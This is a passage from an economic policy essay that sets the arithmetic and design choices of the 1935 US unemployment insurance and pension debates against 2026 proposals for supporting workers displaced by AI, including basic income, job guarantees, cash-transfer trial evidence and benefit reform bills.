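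If three-quarters of the labour force work 40 hours a week and a quarter have no work, dividing the same total hours equally would give everyone 30. Someone who goes from 40 hours to 30 at the same hourly wage loses a quarter of his pay, and an employer who keeps the weekly wage unchanged pays a third more per hour. The bill therefore moved the cost of unemployment from the Treasury to workers or employers. It also relied on an unemployed miner being able to take over the hours that a printer gave up. Shorter hours make more sense when the unemployed have the same skills as those still working than when a whole trade is disappearing.

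The Lundeen bill, named after Representative Ernest Lundeen of Minnesota, came closest to fully compensating people for lost work. It would have used taxes on inheritances and higher incomes to pay unemployed people average local wages for as long as they were out of work, whatever their occupation. It would have covered the farmhands and domestic servants whom the Social Security Act left out, and a typesetter whose trade had disappeared would not have run out of benefits.

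Its weakness, at least in 1935, was cost. Paying 10 million people $1,199 each, the average earnings of 1932, would have cost about $12 billion a year, more than a quarter of the national income and well above what all governments then collected in tax. The cost would have fallen as people found jobs, so it was less hopeless than it looks. However, a benefit equal to the average wage gives anyone who can only earn less a reason to stay on it. This mattered little while there were hardly any jobs, but it would have mattered more in a recovery.

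Senator Huey Long of Louisiana launched Share Our Wealth in 1934. He wanted to confiscate the largest fortunes, cap very high incomes and guarantee every family a homestead worth about $5,000 and an income of at least $2,000 a year. Homesteads for the country's roughly 30 million families would have cost $150 billion. Witte's memorandum put all taxable wealth at less than $240 billion, and much of that was farms, factories and railways that nobody could hand out in equal shares. The income guarantee was more clearly unworkable, because it would have cost $60 billion a year. The country's whole income in 1933 was $46 billion, so even equal sharing would have left the average family below Long's minimum.

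### The Townsend arithmetic

Francis Townsend, an elderly physician in California, proposed paying $200 a month only to citizens who gave up paid work and spent the money within the month. There was no means test, so even millionaires would have qualified. The National Archives' *Social Security* fairly describes the plan as more of an economic recovery scheme than a pension, because Townsend's case depended on the spending benefiting everyone else.

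Witte began with the number of pensioners. He estimated that 11,582,000 people were over 60 in 1935. About 600,000 were not citizens. Some 4.2 million people over 60 had been working in 1930, and if a quarter of those preferred to keep their jobs, roughly another million would drop out. That leaves about 10 million, the figure the movement itself most often used. At $2,400 a year each:

10,000,000 × $2,400 = $24 billion

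$24 billion ÷ $46 billion = 52 percent

The Townsend Plan would have given more than half of the national income to less than 9 percent of the population. Even with 8 million pensioners, the lowest figure in the Townsend literature, it would have cost $19.2 billion a year, or 42 percent of national income. A couple would have received $4,800 a year when, according to the magazine American Heritage, average income per head was $374.

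The Townsend movement's bill proposed to fund its pensions with a 2 percent tax on the gross value of every business transaction. Witte estimated the total value of transactions from bank debits in 141 cities, which came to $442 billion in 1933, and reduced it to about $400 billion because the plan exempted salaries. A 2 percent tax would then raise $8 billion, a third of what the pensions needed, so the rate would have had to be 6 percent. (A later passage gives the yield as $2 billion, which contradicts this calculation and is probably a slip.) Witte doubted that even 2 percent could be collected. Glassware, for instance, was sold 11 times between raw material and customer. If the goods had most of their final value from the start, 11 taxes of 2 percent would add about 24 percent to the price.

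Townsend's supporters answered that the government needed to find only the first month's $2 billion. Pensioners would spend it at once, shopkeepers would spend it again, and the tax on all this new business would pay for the next month's pensions. Witte replied that a 2 percent tax raises $2 billion only if transactions total $100 billion. The pension money would have to change hands 50 times in a month to generate that much new business.

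Witte slightly overstated the plan's difficulty, because the tax would also fall on existing business. Transactions of $400 billion a year would bring in about $670 million a month. Raising the remaining $1.33 billion would take about $67 billion of extra transactions a month. Each pension dollar would then have to change hands some 33 times a month, or more than once a day, which is still not plausible.

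A bigger problem is that the tax reduces spending by the people who pay it. If taxpayers would have spent 90 cents of every dollar taxed, and pensioners spend the whole dollar, moving $24 billion from taxpayers to pensioners adds only $2.4 billion to spending at first. National income would have had to rise by $24 billion, to about $70 billion, to leave everyone under 60 with as much as before. The economy had produced more than that in 1929, so the rise was physically possible, but a transfer of this kind could not have caused it.

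Borrowed money would have worked better as a stimulus, since nobody would have had to cut their spending to pay for it. Witte expected borrowing to end in inflation. That seems too strong for the first few billion dollars, because so many workers and factories were idle, but the plan needed $24 billion every year. All public and private debt in the country was $126 billion at its 1929 peak.

Enforcing the rule that pensioners must spend everything within the month would also have required officials to check the private spending of 10 million people. A smaller payment with no spending rule would have avoided both the cost and the checks, but it would have given up Townsend's promise to end the Depression.

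### What the Act lost without employment assurance

The public jobs came under a separate relief law, passed in April 1935. Congress voted $4.88 billion, and Roosevelt used part of it to set up the Works Progress Administration, the largest of the New Deal work programmes. At its peak in 1938 it employed about 3.3 million people, a minority of the unemployed. It closed in 1943, once war production had created enough jobs.

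Because public jobs were separate from insurance, they depended on yearly votes in Congress, while insurance had its own tax and permanent legal rules. A worker who used up his unemployment benefit had no right to a public job. Many could not get one, because the Works Progress Administration (WPA) generally took only one member of a household and required proof of need. In 1939 Congress ordered the dismissal of most workers who had been on WPA projects for more than 18 months without a break, a rule that was hardest on the people private employers were least likely to rehire.

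The Committee had justified a short cash benefit by saying that a job would follow it, but the benefit stayed short even though the job was no longer provided. This probably did little harm in the booming labour markets of the 1940s, but it left no permanent programme for a mining town or a shrinking trade in ordinary times. The Committee had also wanted government to plan projects in advance, so that it would not have to create work hurriedly during the next slump.

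It is hard to know whether a permanent programme would have worked well. The Committee set no limit on its cost and did not explain what a 50-year-old should do after several years on public projects. Separating it from the Act was still a loss, because the country never learned whether it would work. A government that wants paid work to follow cash benefits today would do well to put both in the same law and fund both.

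### The same choice in proposals about AI

Universal basic income is the best-known proposal for dealing with mass job loss from AI. Like the Townsend Plan, it would pay people regardless of need, but it would not be limited to the old.

A basic income of $1,000 a month would be much more affordable than Townsend's plan. Paying it to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of what the economy produces, whereas Townsend's pensions would have cost half of national income. The difference comes mostly from the size of the payment. Townsend wanted to give each pensioner more than six times the average income per head, while $12,000 a year is about an eighth of output per head today. The net cost to better-off taxpayers would also be lower than the $3.2 trillion total suggests, since many would return the payment in tax. But $3.2 trillion is still a very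 large sum to raise, and $12,000 would replace only a small part of a displaced accountant's wage. A basic income large enough to replace most middle-class wages would, like Townsend's plan, require a very large share of national income.

Supporters of an AI dividend want to pay people out of the profits of AI. In most of the several versions Sperling describes, a public wealth fund would hold shares in AI companies and pay everyone an equal dividend, on the model of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil money and pays Alaskans every year. Another version, universal basic capital, would give people the shares themselves. The appeal is that payments would grow if income moved from workers to the owners of AI.

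The fund must be very large before it can replace any wages. If it paid out 4 percent a year, it would need about $6.75 trillion in assets to pay each adult $1,000 a year, and $81 trillion to pay each adult $1,000 a month. People could also lose their jobs well before the fund was large enough, so a dividend looks more useful as a supplement in a richer economy than as support for the first wave of displaced workers.

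Sperling agrees that government should share out concentrated gains from AI, but he objects to doing so through equal payments. He argues that they undervalue the purpose and social contact people get from work, and do nothing to keep the labour market tight enough for workers to bargain over wages. He also expects them to use up money that could create jobs, especially in care. He wants full employment to be the explicit goal, and would count much care and public service as work that deserves pay.

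His most practical argument is about money. A government that has already committed $3.2 trillion a year to equal payments will find it harder to pay for care workers too, though this argument applies less to a small dividend. His argument about dignity has more public support than economists sometimes allow. The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that 54 percent of Americans wanted government to deal with AI unemployment by creating good-paying jobs, and only 17 percent preferred direct income support. But unemployment was low at the time of the poll, and people might answer differently after a year without work.

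In September 2026 Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee. Her office's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026) describes an enforceable legal right to a public job for every adult who wants one. The jobs would be federally funded and locally managed, in areas such as child care, elder care, transit and environmental protection. In support of the guarantee, she cites unemployment, discrimination and the civil rights movement's demand for full employment, not AI. Even if the resolution were adopted, Congress would still have to pass a law to create the right and provide the money for it.

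Pressley's guarantee differs from the Committee's plan mainly in pay. The Committee wanted public workers to move to private jobs as soon as they could, while Pressley wants public jobs to be good enough that private employers have to raise their own wages. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) gives the minimum as $25 an hour. A full-time year at that rate is $52,000, so hiring the roughly 7 million people now unemployed would cost about $360 billion in wages, plus health insurance, supervision and materials. Far more people could apply, since a large share of American workers earn less than $25 an hour. That may be good for low-paid workers, but it makes the programme's size very hard to predict.

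Smaller versions would reduce this uncertainty. Senator Cory Booker and Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman have proposed trying a job guarantee in up to 15 areas of high unemployment, according to Booker's office in *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot*. Representative Greg Casar's bill of August 2026 would pay for work in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care only if AI causes mass unemployment, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Waiting saves money if the emergency never comes, but the Committee's warning about hastily planned public work applies unless local governments have projects ready.

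Matt Bruenig, who writes about the welfare state, thinks that new kinds of income support are mostly unnecessary. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), he argues that AI creates a familiar problem. Market economies pay people for work or for owning capital, but at any time many people have neither a job nor much capital. Americans already go from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. He proposes generous unemployment benefits, and child allowances, child care, education and health care that do not depend on having a job. Taxes and more public ownership would fund these programs and limit the concentration of wealth.

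Bruenig is right that a government does not need a new theory of income to support people without work, since old-age pensions have done so for decades. His argument is weaker if the new joblessness lasts, because most of the 60 million moves out of work are tolerable only when people soon find another job. The United States also lacks much of the system he describes, so his proposal would need large new laws too. A modest version of the insurance part is already before Congress in a bill from Senator Ron Wyden, which would extend benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumps, as CBS News reported in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

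### What people do when they get cash

The planners of 1935 had almost no experimental evidence on whether cash makes people work less. There is now a good deal, and the most informative American study is probably the trial run by the research organisation OpenResearch, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). The trial randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes in two states to receive $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and a control group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Because assignment was random, the money very likely caused any differences between the two groups.

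Recipients worked somewhat less, and their annual income, excluding the payments, fell by about $2,000 relative to the control group. An earlier version of the paper put the fall at $1,500 and also found a drop of 2.0 percentage points in labour market participation, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024). The difference in payments between the groups was $11,400 a year, so recipients lost about 18 cents of other income for each extra dollar and were still about $9,400 better off. Payments of this size appear to reduce work somewhat without causing people to stop working altogether.

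Vivalt and colleagues also checked whether people used the extra time to prepare for better work. They found no significant effect on how many people completed degrees, although the estimates were generally larger for younger participants. Reported well-being rose in the first year and then returned to the control group's level.

Smaller American trials have had more encouraging results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on employment, the share of people in work rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. Only four of these trials paid 500 or more people, so many of the individual results are imprecise. It seems reasonable to give the OpenResearch trial more weight than a typical pilot, because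 it was large and paid a substantial sum for three years.

In Atlanta, 300 low-income residents received $500 a month. Mureithi (2026), writing for a network that promotes basic income, reports in *Can political leadership help move guaranteed income from temporary pilots* that employment did not change. Recipients were more than twice as likely as the comparison group to be able to pay an unexpected $400 bill. Much more evidence comes from poorer countries. The abstract that Knight (2026) reprints in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis* covers 72 programmes, which on average increased the amount people worked. This is encouraging for cash aid in those countries, but it is weaker evidence about American office workers, because a laid-off accountant, unlike some poor farmers, usually does not need money for tools or stock before he can work more.

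All of these trials gave money to a few people in an economy where most others were working as usual, which is an important limitation when applying their results to automation. In the OpenResearch trial, 58 percent of participants had jobs, according to the US government's Pathways to Work review. No trial has given a whole country a permanent income, raised the taxes to pay for it, and observed the effects as jobs disappeared. If AI greatly reduced the demand for labour, a small fall in willingness to work would matter less, because employers would not be short of applicants.

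### When a job is better than a payment

Sperling argues for jobs partly because people who are out of work for long periods have worse health, more divorces and higher mortality. But they have also lost most of their income, so it is unclear how much of the harm comes from having no work and how much from having no money. OpenResearch's finding that $1,000 a month did not make people feel better for long modestly supports his case. It is weak evidence about displaced workers, though, because most of the participants had not just lost a career.

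The case for public jobs is strongest for young people who cannot get a first job, because cash would support them without giving them work experience. *The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (2026), by Sperling and Waldman, cites Census Bureau research which found that, after the release of ChatGPT, graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI became less likely to be employed at the start of their careers. Sperling also cites evidence that young men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, a New Deal programme of outdoor work, earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. That gain may not carry over to office careers today, which are quite different from forestry work in the 1930s.

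Public jobs do much less for people who are ill or already caring for someone full time. They also become harder to justify if AI can do most of the work more cheaply than people, because the government would be paying for supervision and equipment to produce things that machines could supply. Care is the most likely exception, since many people will probably still want a human to look after their children or parents.

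Jobs also cost much more per person than cash. The wages for one full-time job at $25 an hour would fund payments of $1,000 a month to more than four people. If job losses are concentrated among the young and in a few occupations, governments can probably afford the jobs, and the better evidence on long-term unemployment supports choosing them. If tens of millions of people lose their work within a few years, no government is likely to organise useful jobs for all of them quickly enough, so most would need cash first.

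## Setting the size and length of unemployment benefits

The Committee on Economic Security based unemployment benefits on a tax it thought employers could bear, rather than on what an unemployed family needed to live on. Its actuaries calculated that the tax would pay for ten to fifteen weeks of benefits at half pay.

### How the actuaries reached ten weeks

The actuaries used wage and unemployment data from 1922 to 1933 to model a nationwide scheme operating throughout those years. The scheme would have covered firms with six or more employees and taxed the first $50 of each worker's weekly pay. According to the Committee on Economic Security, a 3 percent tax would have raised about $825 million a year on average, or $10 billion over the period.

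They then assumed that a laid-off worker would draw half his usual wage after a four-week wait. On those terms the money would have paid for up to 14 weeks of benefit per worker. The actuaries thought this too optimistic, partly because the data were poor. They added a safety margin and more detailed rules that capped the benefit at $15 a week, allowed one week of benefit for every four weeks of contributions, and excluded anyone with fewer than 40 weeks of contributions. People who had gone years without claiming could get up to ten extra weeks. Together the changes raised the estimated cost by 28 percent and cut the standard maximum from 14 weeks to 10.

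The actuaries repeated the exercise for higher taxes, for shorter waits, and for the years 1922–30 alone. These are some of their results after the adjustments:

| Payroll tax | Waiting period | Maximum weeks, on 1922–33 experience | Maximum weeks, on 1922–30 experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 4 weeks | 10 | 15 |
| 3 percent | 2 weeks | 8 | 12 |
| 4 percent | 4 weeks | 15 | 24 |
| 4 percent | 2 weeks | 12 | 18 |
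| 5 percent | 4 weeks | 21 | 38 |
| 5 percent | 2 weeks | 17 | 30 |

A 5 percent tax raises two-thirds more money than a 3 percent tax, but it more than doubles the length of benefits, from 10 weeks to 21. The likely reason is that most people find work before they reach the later weeks, so adding those weeks costs less than paying for the first ones, which nearly everyone who loses a job claims. At 5 percent, starting payments two weeks sooner shortens the benefit period by four weeks.

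Workers displaced by machines are the most likely to need the later weeks of benefits. For the same money, a long wait followed by a long benefit suits them better than a short wait followed by a short one, provided they have enough savings to get through the wait. But the later weeks are cheap only while few people reach them, and they would cost much more than they have in the past if automation made long unemployment common.

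Leaving 1931, 1932 and 1933 out of the calculation also raised the maximum benefit period that a 3 percent contribution rate could support, from 10 weeks to 15. The Committee advised states to stay within 15 weeks, though it knew that funds paying benefits for that long would have run out in the early 1930s. It recommended the 10-week maximum only for states that wanted their funds to last through a depression.

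The Committee on Economic Security could have proposed a higher tax. Its Advisory Council (1934), made up of outside advisers, rejected 5 percent and 4 percent by close votes before agreeing on 3 percent. A 5 percent tax would have paid for 38 weeks of benefits if unemployment had stayed at the level of the milder years. The council also voted by a large majority against adding money from the Treasury.

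### One worker's claim

A machinist who earned $24 a week, about the average for 1932, and lost his job after 40 weeks of covered work would have been entitled to ten weeks of benefits, one for every four weeks worked. He would have received nothing for the first four weeks, and then $12 a week from the fifth week to the fourteenth, or $120 in all. Over those 14 weeks he would have lost $336 in wages, so the benefit would have replaced 36 percent of his lost wages, although the formula set the weekly benefit at 50 percent of wages. If he had taken six months to find another job, it would have replaced 19 percent.

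A typesetter on $40 a week would have done slightly worse in proportion to his wage. Half his wage was $20, but the cap limited him to $15, or 38 percent, before counting the four unpaid weeks. If he had gone five years without a claim, bonus weeks would have doubled his entitlement from 10 weeks to 20 and brought his total to $300. The Committee took the idea of bonus weeks from Britain, where a very large share of workers drew nothing for many years.

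The Committee admitted that the benefits were small and that the benefit periods would seem short to many people. But it pointed out that the weekly payments were considerably higher than the average relief grant, and that in ordinary times most people found work before their benefits ran out.

### Insuring a risk that strikes many people at once

A little arithmetic shows how much unemployment a payroll tax can carry. If everyone earns about the same and the fund neither saves nor borrows, then

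people on benefit per 100 at work = 100 × tax rate ÷ replacement rate

A 3 percent tax on wages can fund benefits of 50 percent of wages for six claimants per 100 workers. In good years, the fund has fewer claimants than that and saves the surplus to spend in bad years.

The actuaries estimated that the plan would have covered fewer than 16 million employed workers in 1933, compared with just over 26 million if everyone had had a job. For every 100 insured workers with jobs, more than 60 would have been without one, ten times as many as the tax could have supported at once. The waiting period and the limit on weeks of benefits would have kept most of them from collecting at any given time, but this would have helped only the fund, not the workers.

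The Committee estimated that a fund started in 1922 with a 3 percent tax would have held about $2 billion in 1929 and would have run out within a year or a little more. Contributions would have fallen from about $1,040 million in 1929 to $560 million in 1932, because fewer people were earning wages to tax.

A slump produces millions of unemployment claims and cuts contributions at the same time, whereas a fire insurer can rely on most houses not burning down in the same year. Spreading the risk across firms and states helps when one town or trade is in trouble, but does little when they all are. In a deep slump, the fund needs either very large reserves or a government that can borrow. The Committee noted that European countries had all supported their funds with public money, raised contributions or cut benefits during the Depression. Some economists wanted the federal government to pay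 for American benefits by borrowing and to repay the debt later from other taxes. The Committee declined to judge the idea but left it open for the future.

In 2020 the same thing happened much faster. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, reports in *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) that new claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million when the pandemic shut businesses down. The previous record was 695,000, in October 1982. Congress made benefits larger and longer and opened them to many more workers. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Unemployment Insurance Task Force Final Report* (2024), more than 53 million people received over $880 billion during the pandemic. State offices had to set up three new programmes during the emergency, and they made many mistakes and lost money to organised fraud.

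Whether AI is an insurable risk therefore depends largely on how quickly it displaces workers. If it displaces one occupation after another over twenty years, an ordinary fund can probably cope, since most people will be contributing while a few are claiming. If it displaces many occupations within two or three years, the fund will face something like 1930 or 2020. It could also be worse, because the jobs may not come back. After a slump, people return to work and their employers' contributions refill the fund. Without those contributions, the fund stays empty and a loan to it is hard to repay.

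### The tax credit and what it left to the states

In *An Historical Account of Unemployment Insurance in the Social Security Act*, Witte recalls that most of the staff and most of the Technical Board of officials at first favoured a purely federal system, but could not agree on its details. They then considered a "subsidy" plan, under which the federal government would collect the tax, set the main terms and return the money to states that complied. The outside advisers preferred this plan by nine votes to seven, with the rest absent or not voting.

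The Committee chose the 90 percent tax credit instead because it removed the fear of competition between states that had defeated earlier attempts at unemployment insurance. Witte counts 65 unemployment insurance bills in 24 states in 1933 alone. In seven states, a bill passed one house of the legislature, but none became law.

The credit had other advantages over a subsidy. It did not depend on Congress voting money every year. If the Supreme Court struck down the federal law, the state laws would still stand. It was also quick, which mattered because 44 of the 48 legislatures were due to meet in early 1935 and most would adjourn within about three months. The Committee also feared that states funded by federal grants would always press for larger ones.

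The drawback of this speed was that the Act set no federal minimum for the amount or length of benefits. The outside advisers had wanted every state to pay at least half of average earnings and to cap benefits at no less than $15 a week. The Committee turned such terms into recommendations, arguing that Americans had no experience of their own and should learn from different state laws. This argument was reasonable in 1935, when only Wisconsin had a law, but it became weaker once the states had decades of results to compare.

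### Wisconsin's accounts, pooled funds and experience rating

The states also had to decide whether employers should share the cost of unemployment through a pooled fund, which collects contributions from every employer and pays benefits to any insured worker. Supporters of Wisconsin's separate employer accounts thought that an employer who bore the cost of layoffs would try harder to provide steady work. Commons had first backed a single fund with different rates for different employers, as the Wisconsin bills of the 1920s proposed.

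When each firm has a separate account, a failing firm may not have saved enough to pay its workers' benefits. A firm that employs 100 machinists at $24 a week and pays 2 percent of wages into its own account would save about $2,500 a year. Paying all 100 the full benefit of $120 would cost $12,000, which would take almost five years to save. If the firm closed after two years, the account could pay about 41 of them in full. A new machine that displaced a whole trade would empty the accounts of all the firms in it, and their workers would have no other source of benefits.

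As a compromise, the Committee proposed that states could allow separate accounts if each employer also paid at least 1 percent of its payroll into a common fund, which would help workers whose employer's account had run out. The House of Representatives instead required pooled funds with equal rates for all employers. The Senate restored the states' freedom to choose, without the 1 percent condition, and the final Act followed the Senate's version.

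The Act also allowed experience rating, which charges an employer a higher or lower unemployment tax according to how many of its former workers drew benefits. This keeps part of Wisconsin's incentive to avoid layoffs while paying benefits from a common fund. Congress made it possible by giving employers a federal credit for contributions the state had excused as well as those they had paid. For example, a firm with a payroll of $100,000 whose state has lowered its rate to 1 percent because it rarely lays anyone off pays $1,000 to the state and $300 to the federal government. A firm with the same payroll at the full rate pays $3,000 in total.

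The National Academy of Social Insurance describes experience rating's effect on layoffs as proven, and its task force was cautious about abandoning it. But experience rating also gives employers a reason to contest their former workers' claims and oppose better benefits, and it charges employers for layoffs they could not have prevented.

Experience rating is not a very good way to charge firms for automation. A company that dismisses 100 support staff and automates their work will pay more tax, but it can avoid the increase by waiting for them to leave and hiring no one in their place. So far, AI seems to affect hiring more than layoffs. Employers may even hire more slowly if they expect to pay for dismissing staff later.

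### How states kept their taxes low

Experience rating also brought back the competition among states that the tax credit was meant to end. If a state cut its rates for most employers, the federal tax no longer made up the difference. The 1948 Advisory Council on Social Security's *Unemployment Insurance* counted this among the system's main failings. It found that states were competing to offer low rates, which discouraged better benefits. Rates also tended to fall in good years and rise in bad ones, when employers could least afford to pay.

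The 1948 Council wanted employers and workers each to pay at least 0.6 percent, with no federal credit for anything less. It also proposed federal loans to states whose funds were running out during heavy unemployment. Five members preferred a single national system, arguing that workers moved between states and that 51 separate reserves were unsound. The majority replied that benefits had risen and waiting periods had shortened in most states. Both sides had a point. Very low unemployment after the war let states improve benefits and cut taxes at the same time.

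States can now borrow from the federal government, but they still compete on tax. The federal tax is nominally 6 percent of the first $7,000 a worker earns in a year, or $420. Employers in states that meet the federal rules get a credit of 5.4 percent regardless of their state tax rate, which reduces the federal tax to $42 per worker. States must also tax at least the first $7,000, about a seventh of the average annual wage implied by the National Academy of Social Insurance's figures.

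For roughly half a century before 2011, nearly every state offered up to 26 weeks of benefits, well over twice what the actuaries of 1935 had thought safe in a depression. Several states then shortened that maximum. During and after the recession of 2007–09, federal law stopped states from cutting the size of weekly payments, so those that wanted to save money cut the number of weeks. By mid-2024, 13 states had a maximum below 26 weeks, and at least two more had passed laws to do the same. If a federal minimum protects only one part of the benefit, states may cut another part instead.

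Benefits replaced an average of about 35 to 42 percent of recipients' former pay in 2023, less than the half pay of 1935. They also fell below the standard that two national commissions recommended in 1980 and 1996, which was half of former wages up to a maximum of two-thirds of the average weekly wage. In some states fewer than one in ten unemployed people receives benefits, partly because the rules are strict and partly because many laid-off workers never apply.

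The funds are not well prepared for a severe recession either. The usual test is whether a state has saved enough to pay benefits through one year of an average recession, and 19 states passed it in the first half of 2024. Four states still owed the federal government money at the start of that year, and the debts of California and New York were very large by past standards. States had had less than four years to recover from the worst surge of claims on record, but they may not get much longer to prepare for the next one.

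### What benefits do to spending and the search for work

Unemployment benefits support the economy in a slump because people who have lost their wages spend most of what they receive. An International Monetary Fund study of US counties, cited by the National Academy of Social Insurance, found that each dollar of benefits led to an additional $1.92 of economic activity. Comparisons between counties may overstate the national gain, however, because people elsewhere eventually pay for the money a county receives.

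The Committee made a similar claim for its imaginary fund, saying that $2 billion paid out from 1929 would have had "a most pronounced stabilizing effect at a very crucial time". This seems too hopeful, because the sum was less than 3 percent of what the economy had produced in 1929, and national income had fallen by more than a third by 1933. Even at $1.92 for every dollar, the benefits would have offset only a small part of the fall, and would have mattered far more to the families who received them than to the course of the Depression.

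The main argument against generous benefits is that people will take longer to find work. Pandemic benefits were an unusually strong test of this because, for a time, many people received more than their old wage. The National Academy of Social Insurance reports that claimants still went back to work. In *Resilient by Design*, a paper on policies for workers affected by AI, Marinescu (2025) concludes that benefits generally have a limited effect on how long people take to find work. But the pandemic was a strange time to look for a job, so it is weak evidence that a permanent benefit at full pay would do no harm.

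A longer search can also be worthwhile. The Academy points to research in which slightly longer benefits helped people find jobs that suited them better. A better match probably matters more to a bookkeeper who has to change occupation than to a builder laid off until spring. Marinescu adds that if AI makes jobs scarce throughout the economy, it matters less that benefits discourage work. If three people apply for every job and one of them searches less hard, another is likely to take the job, so total employment hardly changes.

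I think the evidence supports longer benefits more clearly than very high ones.

Extra weeks of benefits go mostly to people who have already failed to find work, while a higher weekly payment goes to every recipient, including those who would have found a job within a month.

### Repairs proposed in 2026

The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), released by Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats in October, would set the minimum benefits missing from the 1935 Act. Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. The weekly benefit would be at least 75 percent of a worker's average weekly pay in the best recent quarter, up to the state's maximum, which could not be lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. States would have until January 2028 to comply. Because the bill sets a minimum for both the payment and the number of weeks,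 states could not protect one and cut the other as they did after 2011.

In a state where the average wage is $1,200 a week, the bill would require a maximum weekly benefit of at least $800. A shop worker earning $800 a week would get $600, or 75 percent of their pay. A programmer earning $2,500 a week might get only $800, or 32 percent. The bill would therefore replace a much larger share of pay for low-paid workers than for the well-paid office workers whom AI may displace. This is defensible because well-paid people usually have more savings, but a family with a large mortgage could still lose its house.

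The bill would also abolish the unpaid waiting week. This is expensive by the actuaries' reasoning of 1935, because almost every claimant would gain from it. It would mainly help people without savings.

Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that the extension to 52 weeks would start once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent. The federal government would pay the whole cost of the extended benefits, instead of the half it normally pays now. This is a sensible answer to the problem of 1929, because the federal government can borrow in a slump much more easily than a state fund can. However, a national trigger would do little for workers whose occupation collapsed while the rest of the economy was doing well.

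The bill has a separate programme of "Transition Wages" for workers displaced by AI who retrain. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), it also includes a jobseeker's allowance for people not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance, such as gig workers.

Like the 1935 Act, the bill uses a federal tax credit for employers to influence state policy. It adds minimum benefits to the conditions a state must meet for its employers to receive the credit. This incentive is weaker than it was in 1938, when the credit was worth up to 2.7 percent of payroll. Today it is worth $378 a worker, or less than 1 percent of an average wage. If better benefits cost employers more than that, a state could in principle save them money by refusing to comply, though it would also lose its federal money for running the unemployment system.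 Congress could strengthen the incentive by taxing more than the first $7,000 of pay.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. It was still a draft in late October, and Blake notes that Democrats lacked a majority in the Senate.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, calls for similar repairs in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (October 2026). It wants larger and longer benefits, common rules on who qualifies, better data to help people find work, and changes to the incentives that lead employers to resist claims. It is wary of a separate programme for AI alone, because officials would struggle to decide who was eligible and Congress might let the programme lapse. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* takes the same view, and prefers a safety net that works in a range of situations without favouring some unemployed workers over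 others.

AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* argues instead that the 1935 Act suited a different era, and that AI could leave people unemployed for a long time before new jobs appear, if they appear at all. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* supports better benefits but agrees that the system was never meant for large, prolonged disruptions. Both are right about the limits of a 26-week benefit, but that doesn't mean the extra help should go only to workers displaced by AI, since a worker whose factory has moved abroad may need just as long to start again.

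### Benefits run by unions

In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes changing who runs unemployment insurance as well as what it pays. Unions and other government-certified worker organisations would run their own unemployment funds alongside those of the states. Workers could choose a union fund, which would pay their benefits, help them find jobs and arrange training. Contributions from employers and workers would go to the chosen fund, and the federal government would subsidise it.

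His model is the Ghent system, in which unions manage unemployment benefits. It is named after the Belgian city where it began and is now best known from the Nordic countries. He expects that unions would steer people towards good jobs because they know their trades, and that workers who dealt with a union while unemployed might join one. More union members would then have a say in how employers introduce AI.

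A fund for one occupation could repeat Wisconsin's problem, because it would receive most of its claims at once if AI displaced that occupation. Hertel-Fernandez partly avoids this by having the state transfer enough money to each union fund to cover its benefits, so the risk stays with the larger pool. A harder problem is that only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and few unions have experience of paying benefits on this scale. The socialist magazine Jacobin also considers the present American system quite bad, but its article *As We Fight for a Bigger Welfare State* (2023) argues against copying the Ghent system. Hertel-Fernandez reports that at least half of voters supported his idea after hearing arguments on both sides, but the poll came from the organisation that published his proposal.

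The most serious objection to the larger plan, PERI's *Solidarity Insurance*, is its cost. The plan would replace 60 percent of wages for at least six months and cover many more people, including strikers. *Solidarity Insurance* estimates that similar reforms might raise the average cost to employers from about 0.6 percent of wages to about 2 percent in good years, or from $300 to $1,000 a year for a worker earning $50,000. A tax on wages also makes employing people slightly more expensive compared with using machines, so it is an awkward way to pay for the effects of automation.

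Hertel-Fernandez replies that employers' contributions have stagnated since the 1980s, and that workers could pay part of the increase in return for better benefits. He would also tax AI platforms to fund an extra benefit for people displaced by AI. A cost of 2 percent is still lower than the 3 percent that Congress imposed on employers during the Depression. Employers may also recover much of the cost by raising wages more slowly, in which case workers are paying for most of their own insurance.

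Contributions of 2 percent of wages could pay a benefit of 60 percent of wages to about three people for every 100 at work. That is enough for a normal year with unemployment near 4 percent, since many unemployed people do not qualify or do not claim. It would not be enough for mass displacement, even with a good reserve, so the federal government would have to promise in advance to cover the shortfall in bad years.

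## Supporting workers whose old jobs do not return

A fund stops paying each worker after a set number of weeks, even if it has plenty of money. The limit the Committee on Economic Security planned suits workers who will soon be rehired, because their skills have kept their value and they need money only until then.

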